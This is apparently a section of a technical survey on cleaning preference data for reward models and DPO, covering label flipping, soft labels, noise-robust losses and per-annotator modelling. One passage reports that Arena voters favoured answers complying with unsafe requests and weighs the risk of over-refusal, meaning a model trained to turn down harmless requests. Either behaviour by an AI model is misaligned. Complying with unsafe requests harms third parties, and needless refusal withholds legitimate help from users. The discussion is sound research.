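### Human-guided flipping in Skywork-Reward-V2

The best evidence for flipping labels comes from Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models. Liu and colleagues collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. They started with human-verified gold labels, which fewer than 20 annotators produced over about nine months. At the reported pace of 2,000 to 3,000 a week, that is roughly 100,000 labels.

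The first stage had eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. In each round, the team fetched unverified pairs similar to the gold pairs that the current reward model found hard. If the model gave the gold label a probability $p$, the number fetched was

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

A gold pair with $p = 0.7$ therefore led to three new pairs, and any pair the model got wrong led to eight. Several language models then labeled the new pairs, using gold examples as a guide. Each model answered repeatedly, and the team combined the answers first within each model and then across models.

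The examples made a large difference. When language models relabeled the gold pairs without human guidance, they matched the gold label on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. With human guidance and retrieved examples, they matched it on 93% and 84%. People working without language-model tools matched it on 81% and 76%. These figures measure how closely each method follows the team's own protocol, which isn't quite the same as whether its labels are correct.

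The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human labeling. The team kept pairs whose labels agreed with the best reward model and used language models, again with gold examples in their prompts, to judge the rest. The team also trained a separate "gold" reward model on human-verified pairs alone. A further filter kept a pair only if its label agreed with this model and with either the language models or the best reward model.

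Liu and colleagues then compared leaving the discarded pairs out with flipping their labels and adding them back. They repeated the comparison without human guidance, using only a reward model and language-model judges. The table shows average scores on six reward-model benchmarks for some of the rounds, which used an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs.

| Round | With human guidance, discards left out | With human guidance, discards flipped | Models only, discards left out | Models only, discards flipped |
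|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 71.0 | 73.0 | 71.0 | 70.5 |
| 1 | 74.0 | 77.0 | 71.5 | 71.0 |
| 3 | 74.8 | 78.8 | 72.0 | 71.5 |
| 5 | 76.8 | 82.0 | 73.4 | 72.8 |
| 8 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 74.2 | 74.5 |

Flipping labels with human guidance raised the score in every comparison, by 2.0 to 5.2 points. Without guidance, flipping changed the score by between −0.8 and +0.3 points. The extra data in the flipped versions probably doesn't explain the gain, since adding 12 million uncurated pairs barely helped. But some of the human-guided flips followed a person's own verdict, so part of the gain comes from human adjudication.

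The final models show a similar gain. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the 26 million retained pairs averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. An experimental version that also trained on flipped pairs from the 14 million discarded pairs averaged 88.6 and scored higher on all seven.

Liu and colleagues also asked people to judge samples of the kept and flipped pairs.

| Models that decided | People agreed with kept label | People agreed with flipped label |
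|---|---|---|
| Older Skywork 8B reward model | 69% | 57% |
| Older Skywork 27B reward model | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| Best model from the first stage | 78% | 79% |
| Gold reward model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold models together | 86% | 92% |

The older models' flips are right more often than wrong, so they pass the simple count. But the flipped labels are less accurate than the labels those models kept, so flipping would leave a higher error rate than dropping. With the best and gold models together, the flipped labels are more accurate than the kept ones, and flipping passes both tests. The paper doesn't give the sample sizes or a separate figure for pairs with no clear winner.

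The dataset also suits flipping. Liu and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of the pairs are objective and about three quarters have low controversy, with information seeking and coding the largest categories. When annotators couldn't decide which response was better, the team discarded the pair instead of sending it to the language models, which reduces the number of arbitrary labels. The team didn't verify the flipped pool further and acknowledges that it may contain noise and judgments that aren't widely shared. The annotators followed written criteria for each pair, which makes labels consistent but may leave out minority preferences.

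### Flipping votes against refusals

A developer may also flip a label that correctly records what somebody wanted. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, did this with votes from Arena, after using a method that finds out which qualities people's choices reward:

1. They turned each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes its meaning, and subtracted one response's embedding from the other's.
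2. They trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small neural network that describes each difference with a few features from a fixed set. Here the set had 32 features, and about four were active for each pair.
3. A language model looked at five pairs with high values of each feature and described it in words, such as "refuses user's request". A second model labeled 300 other pairs using only the description, and the researchers kept descriptions whose labels matched the feature's values better than chance.
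4. They estimated how each feature affected the vote while controlling for length:

$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $z$ is the value of the feature, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the feature predicts the vote.

On Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points, the largest effect of any feature. Avoiding sexual descriptions or roleplay lowered it by 14 points. Movva and colleagues read pairs with high values of the refusal feature and found that one response correctly refused a toxic request, while the other often complied with unsafe content. Users overwhelmingly chose the less safe response. In Anthropic-HH the preference was reversed, and helping with violent or illegal activity lowered a response's predicted win rate by 14 points.

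Movva and colleagues then flipped the preference labels on up to 1,000 Arena pairs with the highest values of the refusal feature and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the resulting dataset. On the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%, accuracy rose from 8.9% with the original votes to 46.2% with 1,000 flips. Accuracy on everything else, including math and following instructions, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

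The original score was far below chance, so the Arena votes had trained the reward model to score unsafe answers higher. Flipping labels has the largest effect in such cases, because a model trained on the original labels would confidently favor the wrong answers. But 46.2% is still low, since a Skywork model with only a billion parameters scores 87.3% on the same test. The comparison was also with unchanged votes, so it doesn't show how much safer the model would have become if the same pairs had been dropped.

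In the votes that Movva and colleagues call misaligned, users chose the answer they wanted from two options, so the votes aren't labeling mistakes. The flipped row records a preference for a refusal that the user rejected. The researchers corrected the reward model's behavior, not the labels, by replacing the votes with a safety policy.

There is a good argument for correcting Arena votes with a model. Arena users vote on requests they made themselves, while the harm from helping with those requests can fall on someone else. They also aren't a representative sample of the people a deployed model will affect. Leaving their votes unchanged trains a reward model that nearly always scores an unsafe answer above a safe one. A developer that mixes Arena with Anthropic-HH trains its model on conflicting preferences about refusals, and has to decide which to follow.

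The argument against flipping these votes is that people may vote against a refusal for reasons other than wanting a harmful answer. The refusal may have been unnecessary, in which case flipping the vote would teach the model to turn down harmless requests. This risk is real enough that *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a separate judge on harmless prompts to reward the model for not refusing. The user may also have disliked how the model refused. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) cites research showing that people generally prefer refusals that explain themselves and offer alternatives. Flipping a vote against a curt refusal rewards the model for being curt as well as for being cautious. A developer could also use the same method to override any other preference it dislikes, including political ones.

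Overriding votes seems defensible for clearly harmful requests that a written policy covers. The developer should review the prompts, since a high feature value doesn't guarantee that the refusal was right. The developer should also keep the original vote next to the policy label so that other researchers can use the dataset to study what people chose.

### Why removal won in PrefCleanBench

These gains seem to conflict with Yeh and Li's finding that removing suspect pairs usually beats flipping them. The most likely explanation is that their flags were less precise. Their committee consisted of public reward models, and people agreed with only about 60% of the flips produced by the older Skywork models, which are also public. If the committee was similar, 100 flips would fix about 60 labels and break about 40. That would add about 20 correct labels overall, but it would still be a net loss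 if a wrong label does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a right label does good. Yeh and Li had no verified labels to measure their flags' precision, so this explanation is a guess.

Skywork also based its flips on information that wasn't in the original labels, and the web searches and code checks behind the gold labels mattered. In a separate test, curation by people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised a reward model's average score by 0.4 points, compared with 3.2 points for the full protocol. Language models curating without human help added only 0.1 points in another test. Movva and colleagues brought in a different kind of outside information by deciding in advance which behavior the labels should favor and then testing for it. Yeh and Li flipped labels without verified answers or a policy on which behavior to favor.

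Some of the flagged pairs in PrefCleanBench also had poor prompts and two poor responses, problems that flipping the label can't fix. A reward model can still learn something from such a pair if one response is slightly less bad. But Yeh and Li trained their language models to imitate the chosen responses before DPO, so a flip only changed which poor response the models learned to copy. Liu and colleagues tested reward models, as did Movva and colleagues, and reward models aren't trained to imitate responses. Their results may therefore overstate how much flipping would help when DPO follows imitation training.

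### Errors that models share

Agreement among several models is reassuring only if their errors are fairly independent. Suppose a dataset has 800 right labels and 200 wrong ones, and six models each judge a pair correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, flagging only the labels that all six models disagree with catches about 52 wrong labels and almost no right ones, a precision of 99.9%.

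Now suppose that the models share a weakness, such as a bias toward long answers, that makes all six wrong on 5% of pairs. They will unanimously flag 40 correct labels and about 50 wrong ones, so precision falls to 55%. Adding six more models with the same weakness lowers precision to 25%, because all twelve still flag the same 40 correct labels but are less likely to agree unanimously on the wrong ones.

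In practice, the models in a committee are likely to share weaknesses. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on the RewardBench leaderboard descended from the same base model or were trained on very similar data, and Yeh and Li chose their committee from that leaderboard. Combining the two older Skywork models didn't improve their flips at all. Language models from different developers may make more varied mistakes, but they also share a lot of training data.

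When the model in training flags the labels to correct, an early error can lead it to flip a correct label, and training on the flipped label strengthens the error. PLC-DPO delays its corrections for this reason. When Cho and colleagues removed the delay and the confidence check, performance fell below that of ordinary DPO. They acknowledge that the method can still fail if the trained model and its starting model share systematic errors.

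Ordinary accuracy tests may not reveal how much mislabeled data has damaged a reward model. Wu trained reward models on Anthropic-HH after swapping a random share of the labels. The average reward gap between chosen and rejected responses halved when 16% of labels were swapped for one model and 33% for a larger one, yet accuracy on pairs barely reflected this. As the share of swapped labels rose to half, the correlation between reward and response length grew from 0.16 to 0.39. A curator who uses a reward model trained on noisy labels to find wrong labels may therefore flip labels in favor of longer answers.

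The best safeguard is to check a random sample of flagged pairs by hand before flipping the rest. The reviewers shouldn't see the original label or the model's verdict, and they should be able to answer that neither response is better. The sample gives direct estimates of $q$ and $u$, but it may need to be large. Suppose 40% of flagged pairs are labeled wrong, 30% are labeled right and 30% have no correct order. In a sample of 100, wrong labels would outnumber right ones by 10 on average, with a standard error of about 8. The reviewers would need to check about 280 pairs for the expected difference to reach two standard errors. If flips are right 92% of the time, as in Skywork's sample, 25 pairs are enough.

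## Soft labels and losses that allow for wrong labels

Dropping, voting and flipping leave a disputed pair with either no label or a single winner. A curator can instead change the loss to account for the disagreement. A soft label trains the model toward the share of annotators who chose each response. Other losses keep one winner per row but assume that some of the recorded winners are wrong. The formulas are similar, but soft labels treat a dissenting vote as information, while the other losses treat it as a mistake.

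### The loss for a split vote

Let $\Delta = r(x, y_A) - r(x, y_B)$ be the reward gap and $p$ the share of annotators who preferred A. The Bradley-Terry loss with a soft label is

$$\ell(\Delta) = -p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary loss. Its slope is $\sigma(\Delta) - p$, so it reaches its minimum where $\sigma(\Delta) = p$, which means

$$\Delta^* = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

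For the necklace pair, with three votes for the long answer and two for the short one, the best gap is $\log 1.5 \approx 0.41$. A 4–1 vote gives 1.39. A 5–0 vote has no best gap, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

If the model already scores the long answer 2 points higher, training on a hard label still widens the gap (slope of size 0.12), while training on the soft label narrows it (slope of size 0.28).

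Storing the five votes as separate rows leads to the same result, because

$$-3\log\sigma(\Delta) - 2\log\sigma(-\Delta) = 5\big[-0.6\log\sigma(\Delta) - 0.4\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

The right side is the soft-label loss with a weight of five. Pooling every vote without the annotators' identities therefore gives the same result as a weighted soft label, apart from small effects of the order of the rows in training. The weight matters only if some pairs have more votes than others. In practice the fit can be poor, since the ordinary reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained on all votes still scored one response clearly higher on disputed pairs.

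A soft label limits how far DPO shifts a model toward the majority's choice, but the shift can still be large. A target of 0.6 doesn't mean that the trained model will give the long answer 60% of the time. In DPO, the reward gap is $\beta$ times the change in the log odds of one response over the other. At the common setting $\beta = 0.1$, the best gap for a 3–2 vote multiplies the starting model's odds of the long answer over the short one by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. For a 4–1 vote, the factor is about a million.

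### When there are only a few votes

Five votes give a rough estimate of how many people prefer A. If the observed share is 0.6, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{5}} \approx 0.22$$

so the true share could easily be below one half. Unanimous votes are a bigger problem. If 80% of people prefer A, five random annotators will all choose A about a third of the time, and the soft label will then push for an unlimited gap.

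Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, proposed a Bayesian correction. They start with a symmetric prior, Beta$(c, c)$, over the share of people who prefer A, and use the average of the distribution after seeing the votes. With $v_A$ votes for A and $v_B$ for B, the target is

$$\hat p = \frac{v_A + c}{v_A + v_B + 2c}$$

This is the same as adding $c$ imaginary votes to each side. With $c = 1$, the necklace vote gives $4/7 \approx 0.57$ instead of 0.6, and the best gap falls from 0.41 to 0.29. A 5–0 vote gives $6/7 \approx 0.86$, with a finite gap of 1.79. The correction shrinks as votes accumulate, so a 14–9 vote moves only from 0.61 to 0.60.

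The main experiment used Reddit comments from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP). The dataset counts a comment's "votes" as upvotes minus downvotes, plus one. Since a reader can upvote both comments or neither, scores of 101 and 9 don't mean that 110 people chose between the two. Cho, Park and Lee trained two models and had GPT-4 Turbo compare their answers with those of the same models before preference training. The table shows win rates on 805 prompts from outside the dataset. Label smoothing here gives every pair the same soft target, either 0.9 or 0.7.

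| Loss | Pythia 2.8B | LLaMA 7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.9% | 32.7% |
| Label smoothing, target 0.9 | 51.6% | 35.0% |
| Label smoothing, target 0.7 | 49.6% | 52.1% |
| DPO with VPO targets | 57.1% | 55.4% |

The standard deviations are about 1.5 points, so VPO's lead over DPO on Pythia could be chance. On LLaMA, ordinary DPO made the model much worse, while a fixed target of 0.7 left it about as good as before. Most of VPO's gain there probably comes from limiting how far the reward gap can grow, and a smaller part from taking into account which pairs were close. But fixed smoothing hurt Pythia and VPO didn't, so a target that varies by pair looks safer than a constant one.

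Cho, Park and Lee also ran VPO on UltraFeedback, which has GPT-4 scores instead of votes. They turned each score $s$ into $2^s$ votes, so a one-point lead counts as roughly a 2-to-1 majority. The win rate on UltraFeedback's own prompts rose from 50.1% to 57.4%. On outside prompts, the raw win rate rose from 53.9% to 56.9%, but the length-adjusted win rate fell from 58.1% to 56.6%.

### Geometric averaging

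*Geometric averaging* starts from a different idea of what the soft label is for. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (Furuta and colleagues, 2024) replaces the probability of the chosen response in DPO with a weighted geometric mean of both responses' probabilities, $\pi(y_A)^{p}\,\pi(y_B)^{1-p}$, and swaps the exponents for the rejected response. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

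$$\ell_{\text{geo}}(\Delta) = -\log\sigma\big((2p-1)\Delta\big)$$

A 3–2 vote multiplies the gap by 0.2, an even vote by zero, and a unanimous vote by one, which is ordinary DPO.

When the gap is zero, the geometric loss and the soft-label loss push with the same strength, $p - 0.5$. For a 3–2 vote this is 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a hard label. For the same vote, the soft-label loss stops pushing at a gap of 0.41 and pulls back beyond it, while the geometric loss still pushes toward the majority's choice, with a strength of 0.08 at a gap of 2. The geometric loss in effect treats a close vote as weak evidence that the majority is right, so its final gap can't be read as an estimate of how many people agree.

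Because its updates are smaller, the geometric version also needs a larger $\beta$. In one test, DPO did best at 0.1 and the geometric version at 0.3. With those settings, a pair at a gap of zero gets a larger update than in DPO if $p$ is above two thirds and a smaller one if $p$ is below that. The method therefore works partly as a gradual filter on close pairs.

Furuta and colleagues trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, on six datasets. A larger model, PaLM 2-L, supplied all the soft labels, and they derived the hard labels for DPO from the same scores. Three of the datasets cover everyday plans, such as the steps for going to see a movie. "Skewed" and "Stairs" are versions with fewer confident labels. The table shows how often PaLM 2-L preferred the trained model's response to one from GPT-4.

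| Loss | Reddit summaries | Anthropic helpful | Anthropic harmless | Plans | Plans, Skewed | Plans, Stairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels (DPO) | 4.0% | 16.2% | 41.0% | 66.2% | 67.6% | 65.9% |
| Ordinary soft labels | 3.8% | 16.1% | 39.5% | 35.7% | 44.6% | 46.2% |
| Geometric averaging | 4.7% | 19.8% | 43.3% | 72.4% | 72.4% | 68.9% |

Training with ordinary soft labels gave worse results than training with hard labels on every dataset, by 20 to 31 points on the plans. Yet the model trained with soft labels was the best on average at predicting which of two plans PaLM 2-L would prefer. Hard-label DPO predicted 94.0% of labels correctly on pairs like those in training, but only 61.6% when one of the plans came from GPT-4.

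Furuta and colleagues' explanation is that predicting preferences and writing good responses are different goals. In a toy problem with 100 possible actions, the soft-label loss fitted the data accurately, but the resulting policy's most likely action was a common one with a low reward. A language model that always outputs its most likely response has the same problem. This suggests using ordinary soft labels for a reward model that should estimate how many people prefer a response, and geometric averaging when training a language model with DPO. The evidence for geometric averaging is weaker than it looks in the table, because PaLM 2-L both wrote the labels and judged the results, with no human votes involved.

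### Soft scores from AI judges

Datasets with several human votes per pair are expensive, so researchers often get soft labels from a model. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, list three ways to do this with a language model as judge:

- ask the same question many times and take the share of answers that favor A
- ask the judge for a numerical score
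- read off the probabilities the judge assigns to the two possible answers, "1" and "2", and rescale them to add up to one

A reward model can supply a score too, through $\sigma(\Delta)$.

All of these measure one model's uncertainty about its own answer. A judge can be 95% sure about a pair on which people split evenly, for example because it strongly favors long answers. Asking it the same question repeatedly measures the randomness in its sampling, not how much people disagree. Furuta and colleagues found that PaLM 2-L's scores on popular preference datasets mostly lay between 0.95 and 1, and they had to construct new pairs to get enough uncertain ones. Human annotators disagree far more, at least in MultiPref, where they diverge on 39% of pairs.

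A score near 0.5 is also ambiguous. Researchers usually average a judge's scores over both orders of the responses to cancel position bias. If a judge gives a 90% probability to whichever response comes first, the average is exactly 0.5, the same as for a judge that gives each response 50% in both orders.

Kim and colleagues allow for errors in the soft score $q$ by training on the worst case for the model within the range

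$$q \pm \sqrt{\rho\, q(1-q)}$$

where $\rho$ sets the width. This has the same form as the standard error of a vote, so $\rho = 0.2$ allows for one standard error with five voters. The range for a 3–2 vote is then 0.38 to 0.82. Since it includes 0.5, the best gap is zero and the method treats the pair as a tie. A 4–1 vote gets a gap of 0.49 instead of 1.39. A 5–0 vote gets no correction, because the range shrinks to nothing at $q = 1$. VPO handles that case better.

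The method's caution can lower its win rate. On UltraFeedback, with soft scores from a reward model, its three versions won between 40.3% and 43.2% of comparisons with the dataset's chosen responses, while DPO won 43.8%. They also trailed DPO when Kim and colleagues mixed in 30% reversed preferences, and led only at 60%, by 1 to 2 points. At 60%, the training target favors the worse response in every pair, so the lead mainly shows that the method learns less from wrong labels.

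### Losses that assume a hidden correct label

Label smoothing, which appears in the DPO literature as "conservative DPO", assumes that each recorded label is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. If $\Delta$ is now the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{smooth}}(\Delta) = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\Delta) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

Label smoothing is the soft-label loss with $p = 1 - \varepsilon$ for every pair. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the gap that minimizes a pair's loss is at most $\log 9 \approx 2.2$. When each pair has only one vote, VPO with $c = 1$ reduces to label smoothing with $\varepsilon = 1/3$.

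Smoothing makes the model less confident, but it doesn't undo the errors. Suppose everyone prefers A, and 10% of the recorded labels are reversed by accident. The data already show only 90% support for A, and smoothing lowers the target further, to 82%. Robust DPO, a 2024 method by Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, corrects in the opposite direction by subtracting the second term:

$$\ell_{\text{robust}}(\Delta) = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\Delta) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\Delta)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

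If labels flip at random at rate $\varepsilon$, this loss, averaged over the flips, equals the ordinary loss on the correct labels. In the example, the target returns to 100%.

Robust DPO corrects for wrong labels only on average. It pushes the model toward each row's recorded winner with the strength of ordinary DPO plus $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so it pushes harder than DPO on every row, including the mislabeled ones. The method relies on other rows with similar pairs to cancel the excess, which may not happen in a large model that can memorize each pair separately.

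### What a 60% vote can mean

The 3–2 necklace vote has at least three explanations. Perhaps three in five people prefer long answers, so more votes would settle near 0.6 and a gap of 0.41 is right. Perhaps the prompt is ambiguous, and 60% of readers assume that the person asking wants detailed advice. Each reading may then have a clear winner, and a gap of 0.41 fits neither. Or perhaps the long answer is better, with each annotator choosing wrongly 40% of the time. A soft label would then make the model less confident than it should be.

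These cases can produce the same votes, so choosing a loss amounts to choosing an explanation of the votes. The table shows each loss's target share of support for A when the votes split 3 to 2.

| Treatment of the vote | Target share for A | Best reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Soft label | 60% | 0.41 |
| VPO, $c = 1$ | 57% | 0.29 |
| Label smoothing on each vote, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 58% | 0.32 |
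| Label smoothing on the majority label, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 90% | 2.20 |
| Robust DPO on each vote, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 62.5% | 0.51 |
| Robust DPO on each vote, $\varepsilon = 0.3$ | 75% | 1.10 |
| Robust DPO on each vote, $\varepsilon = 0.4$ | 100% | No limit |

The robust DPO target is the share of correct labels favoring A that would produce a 60% vote for A after a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels are flipped, which is $(0.6 - \varepsilon)/(1 - 2\varepsilon)$. At an assumed error rate of 40%, the target becomes 100% for A, because careless annotators who all preferred A would be expected to produce two dissenting votes. If the two dissenters simply like short answers, the same calculation discards a real preference, and the training loss won't show it. Asking the same annotators again would help distinguish these cases far more than a better formula would.

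### A separate error rate for each pair

A constant $\varepsilon$ is unrealistic, since people make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, a paper from the AAAI conference, let it vary. Their method, FA-DPO, uses the loss

$$\ell_{\text{FA}}(\Delta) = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,\sigma(\Delta) + \varepsilon_x\,(1-\sigma(\Delta))\big]$$

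where $\varepsilon_x$ is the estimated probability that somebody or something reversed the label of pair $x$. The expression in brackets is the chance of seeing the recorded label, whether it is correct or flipped. A logistic regression predicts $\varepsilon_x$ from the responses' lengths, how probable the model finds them, and their current rewards. Training begins with a warm-up for the regression, then alternates between updating it and updating the language model.

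The next table compares how strongly each loss pushes toward the recorded winner when $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

| Loss | Model favors the rejected response by 2 | No gap | Model favors the chosen response by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Label smoothing | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Robust DPO | 1.01 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| FA-DPO | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

FA-DPO differs most where the model's preference contradicts the label, and there it halves the push toward the preferred response. RE-PO, a method by Cao and colleagues, weights each label by how far the model agrees with it and how reliable the annotator is. It gives the same push as FA-DPO if the annotator's reliability is $1 - \varepsilon_x$. RE-PO attributes errors to the annotator, while FA-DPO attributes them to features of the pair. If $\varepsilon_x$ exceeds 0.5, FA-DPO trains the model toward the rejected response, which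 RE-PO usually does not do.

Xu and colleagues tested this by corrupting UltraFeedback. They first removed pairs with close scores, which cut the training set from 61,100 pairs to 42,400. They then built a random logistic model on the same kinds of features that FA-DPO uses, and flipped every label that the model gave a high enough flip probability. In these runs, FA-DPO was given only the length features. The table shows results for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. Accuracy is the share of clean test pairs that the Pythia model ranked correctly, and the win rate is against the same model before preference training, with DeepSeek-V3 as judge.

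| Loss | Accuracy, no flips | 20% flips | 40% flips | Win rate, no flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% | 67.0% | 56.4% | 64.4% |
| Label smoothing | 67.2% | 59.0% | 53.9% | 66.7% | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| Robust DPO | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% | 65.6% | 54.9% | 57.8% |
| FA-DPO | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% | 66.9% | 66.9% | 69.8% |

FA-DPO had a large lead in accuracy when some labels were flipped, but its win rate was only 1 to 3 points higher than that of plain label smoothing. Larger models gained more. With 40% of labels flipped, Llama-3.1-8B won 68.5% of comparisons after FA-DPO and 56.1% after either DPO or label smoothing. Robust DPO's accuracy fell below chance at 40% flips, so a correction that assumes uniform errors can do badly when the errors follow a pattern.

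The results without added flips are the closest to a curator's real situation, because the only errors FA-DPO had to find were those already in UltraFeedback. Accuracy was 5 points higher than with DPO, but the win rate didn't improve. The test set also excluded pairs with close scores, so the results provide little evidence about near-ties.

The flips also suited the method, because a logistic model generated them and FA-DPO uses the same kind of model to predict them. The flip probabilities depended heavily on length, and FA-DPO's predictions correlated with the true probabilities at 0.94. Human disputes aren't guaranteed to fit a logistic model, and length is a risky clue to wrong labels, because verbosity was the most common cause of the disputes that Zhang and colleagues read. If people often disagree about pairs with very different lengths, FA-DPO can learn that such pairs have a high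 error rate and discount or reverse their labels, even though the annotators meant what they chose.

### Simulated noise and real disputes

Most tests of these losses flip some labels in a dataset and check whether the method recovers the originals. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, introduce SelectiveRM, which compares each label with the model's predictions for similar examples and leaves out the share of the data that fits worst. They argue that real label errors depend on the example, but their main test flips labels at a fixed rate of 20%. SelectiveRM had the lowest squared error of 17 methods on all three datasets. On HelpSteer, its error was 0.063, compared with 0.083 for ordinary training. But the labels were scores for single responses, split into high and low, so the test didn't involve preference pairs.

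Pan and colleagues also estimated the noise in five public datasets with Cleanlab, a tool that flags suspicious labels. It flagged 1% to 6% of the labels in three of them, 39% in Anthropic-HH and 48% in SHP. They ran their experiments on the three cleanest so that they could treat the original labels as the truth. This is sensible for measuring recovery, but it leaves out the datasets where the problem looked worst. The high figures may not be error rates, though. The total for Anthropic-HH is 321,600, twice its 160,800 training pairs, which suggests that each response got its own label of good or bad. The tool would then flag a good response that was rejected only because the other one was better.

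Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, built a reward model that represents its uncertainty and relies on a small number of features. They trained it on 40,000 pairs with noise rates from 10% to 40%, and at 40% it beat an ordinary reward model by up to 16.7%. Their other experiments, on unaltered data, are more useful to a curator because they compared ordinary training with label smoothing, a method designed for noisy labels. Smoothing had no consistent benefit on the noise already in the data. Across two base models, two dataset sizes and four test sets, it raised accuracy in 7 of 16 comparisons, lowered it in 7 and made no difference in 2.

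Random flips are an easier problem than real disagreement. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short answer, and a researcher flips 30% of the labels at random. The recorded support is

$$0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.54$$

which still favors the short answer. As long as the flip rate is below one half, random flips never reverse a majority, and enough data will restore the right order even with the ordinary loss. Now suppose instead that 30% of annotators always pick the longer answer without reading. Recorded support for the short answer is $0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.42$, so the order reverses, and collecting more votes only makes the model surer of the wrong one.

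Random flips also land on obvious pairs as often as on close ones, whereas people disagree mostly when the responses are close or appeal to different tastes. A flipped label on an obvious pair is easier to detect, so random flips overstate the performance of methods that look for labels the model gives a low probability. Every simulated flip also has a known correct answer, so a method scores higher each time it overrules the dissenting label. If some people want a long answer and others want a short one, a method that always overrules the dissenters would score well against the majority's label and still be wrong about what people want.

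## Modeling annotators' differences instead of resolving them

A reward model that gives each response one score can represent disagreement only by giving two responses similar scores. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models do this. They trained separate models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and using either majority labels or every annotator's label. They then evaluated the models on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset.

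A model trained on merged labels to predict HelpSteer2's five-point ratings scored the two responses in a pair 1.57 points apart on average when no annotator rejected the majority's choice. The average gap was 1.22 on diverging pairs, 1.34 on pairs with significant preferences on both sides, and 0.86 on pairs that most annotators called a tie. The gap under strong disagreement was therefore closer to the gap under agreement than to the gap for ties.

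Bradley-Terry models had the same problem. A model trained on MultiPref's majority labels gave its favored response an average 79% chance of winning on agreed pairs and was about as confident on diverging ones. Training on every label lowered the figure for agreed pairs to 67%, but the model still didn't separate them from diverging pairs. On HelpSteer2, the figures for agreed pairs were 75% with majority labels and 72% with every label. This measure can't fall below 50% because it is the chance of winning for the response the model favors, so even a pair that all annotators call a tie will usually score somewhat above 50%.

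A single score per answer can't represent some patterns of votes. Switching from pooled votes to soft labels doesn't help, because both train toward the same gap in scores. Suppose half of people would rate a joking answer 5 and half would rate it 1, while everyone would rate a plain answer 3 and a poor one 2. The joke beats the plain answer half the time, so a Bradley-Terry model has to give the two equal scores. It must then predict that they beat the poor answer equally often, although the plain answer always does and the joke does only half the time.

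### Predicting each person's choice

Developers can train a model to predict each annotator's judgment separately, as *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) did for subjective classification tasks such as detecting hate speech. Most of the neural network is shared and trains on the whole dataset, but each annotator has a separate output that trains only on the items that person labeled. Developers can still take a majority vote among the outputs. On seven tasks, this approach matched or beat the baseline models, and its uncertainty estimates tracked human disagreement better than the usual ones.

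If a model has a separate output for each of many annotators, each output has few examples to learn from. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and predicts labels for each group. Its best versions outperformed both majority voting and separate models for individuals, with less training. The tasks were also text classification, not preference pairs.

For preference pairs, a team at Google DeepMind built a reward model that takes the rater into account. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, assume that people care about the same qualities but weight them differently:

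$$P(y_A \succ y_B \mid x, h) = \sigma\big(w_h \cdot [\phi(x, y_A) - \phi(x, y_B)]\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is a list of features that all raters share, and $w_h$ holds the weights that rater $h$ gives them. Training learns both, so nobody has to name the features in advance. For a new user, the developer freezes the features and fits only that user's weights from a few comparisons.

Suppose annotators 1, 2 and 3 of the necklace pair each choose the long answer 80% of the time, and annotators 4 and 5 each choose the short one 80% of the time. Giving everyone the long answer matches the annotators' choices 56% of the time, while giving each person their usual favorite matches them 80% of the time. Barreto and colleagues found that their model helped more when there were more raters and when the raters differed more. Modeling differences gains nothing when everyone agrees, and the more flexible model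 may need more data to do as well as an ordinary one.

They also derived a bound on the difference between a model's loss on the training sample and its loss on the whole population. With $m$ raters and $n$ comparisons from each, the main term is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}$$

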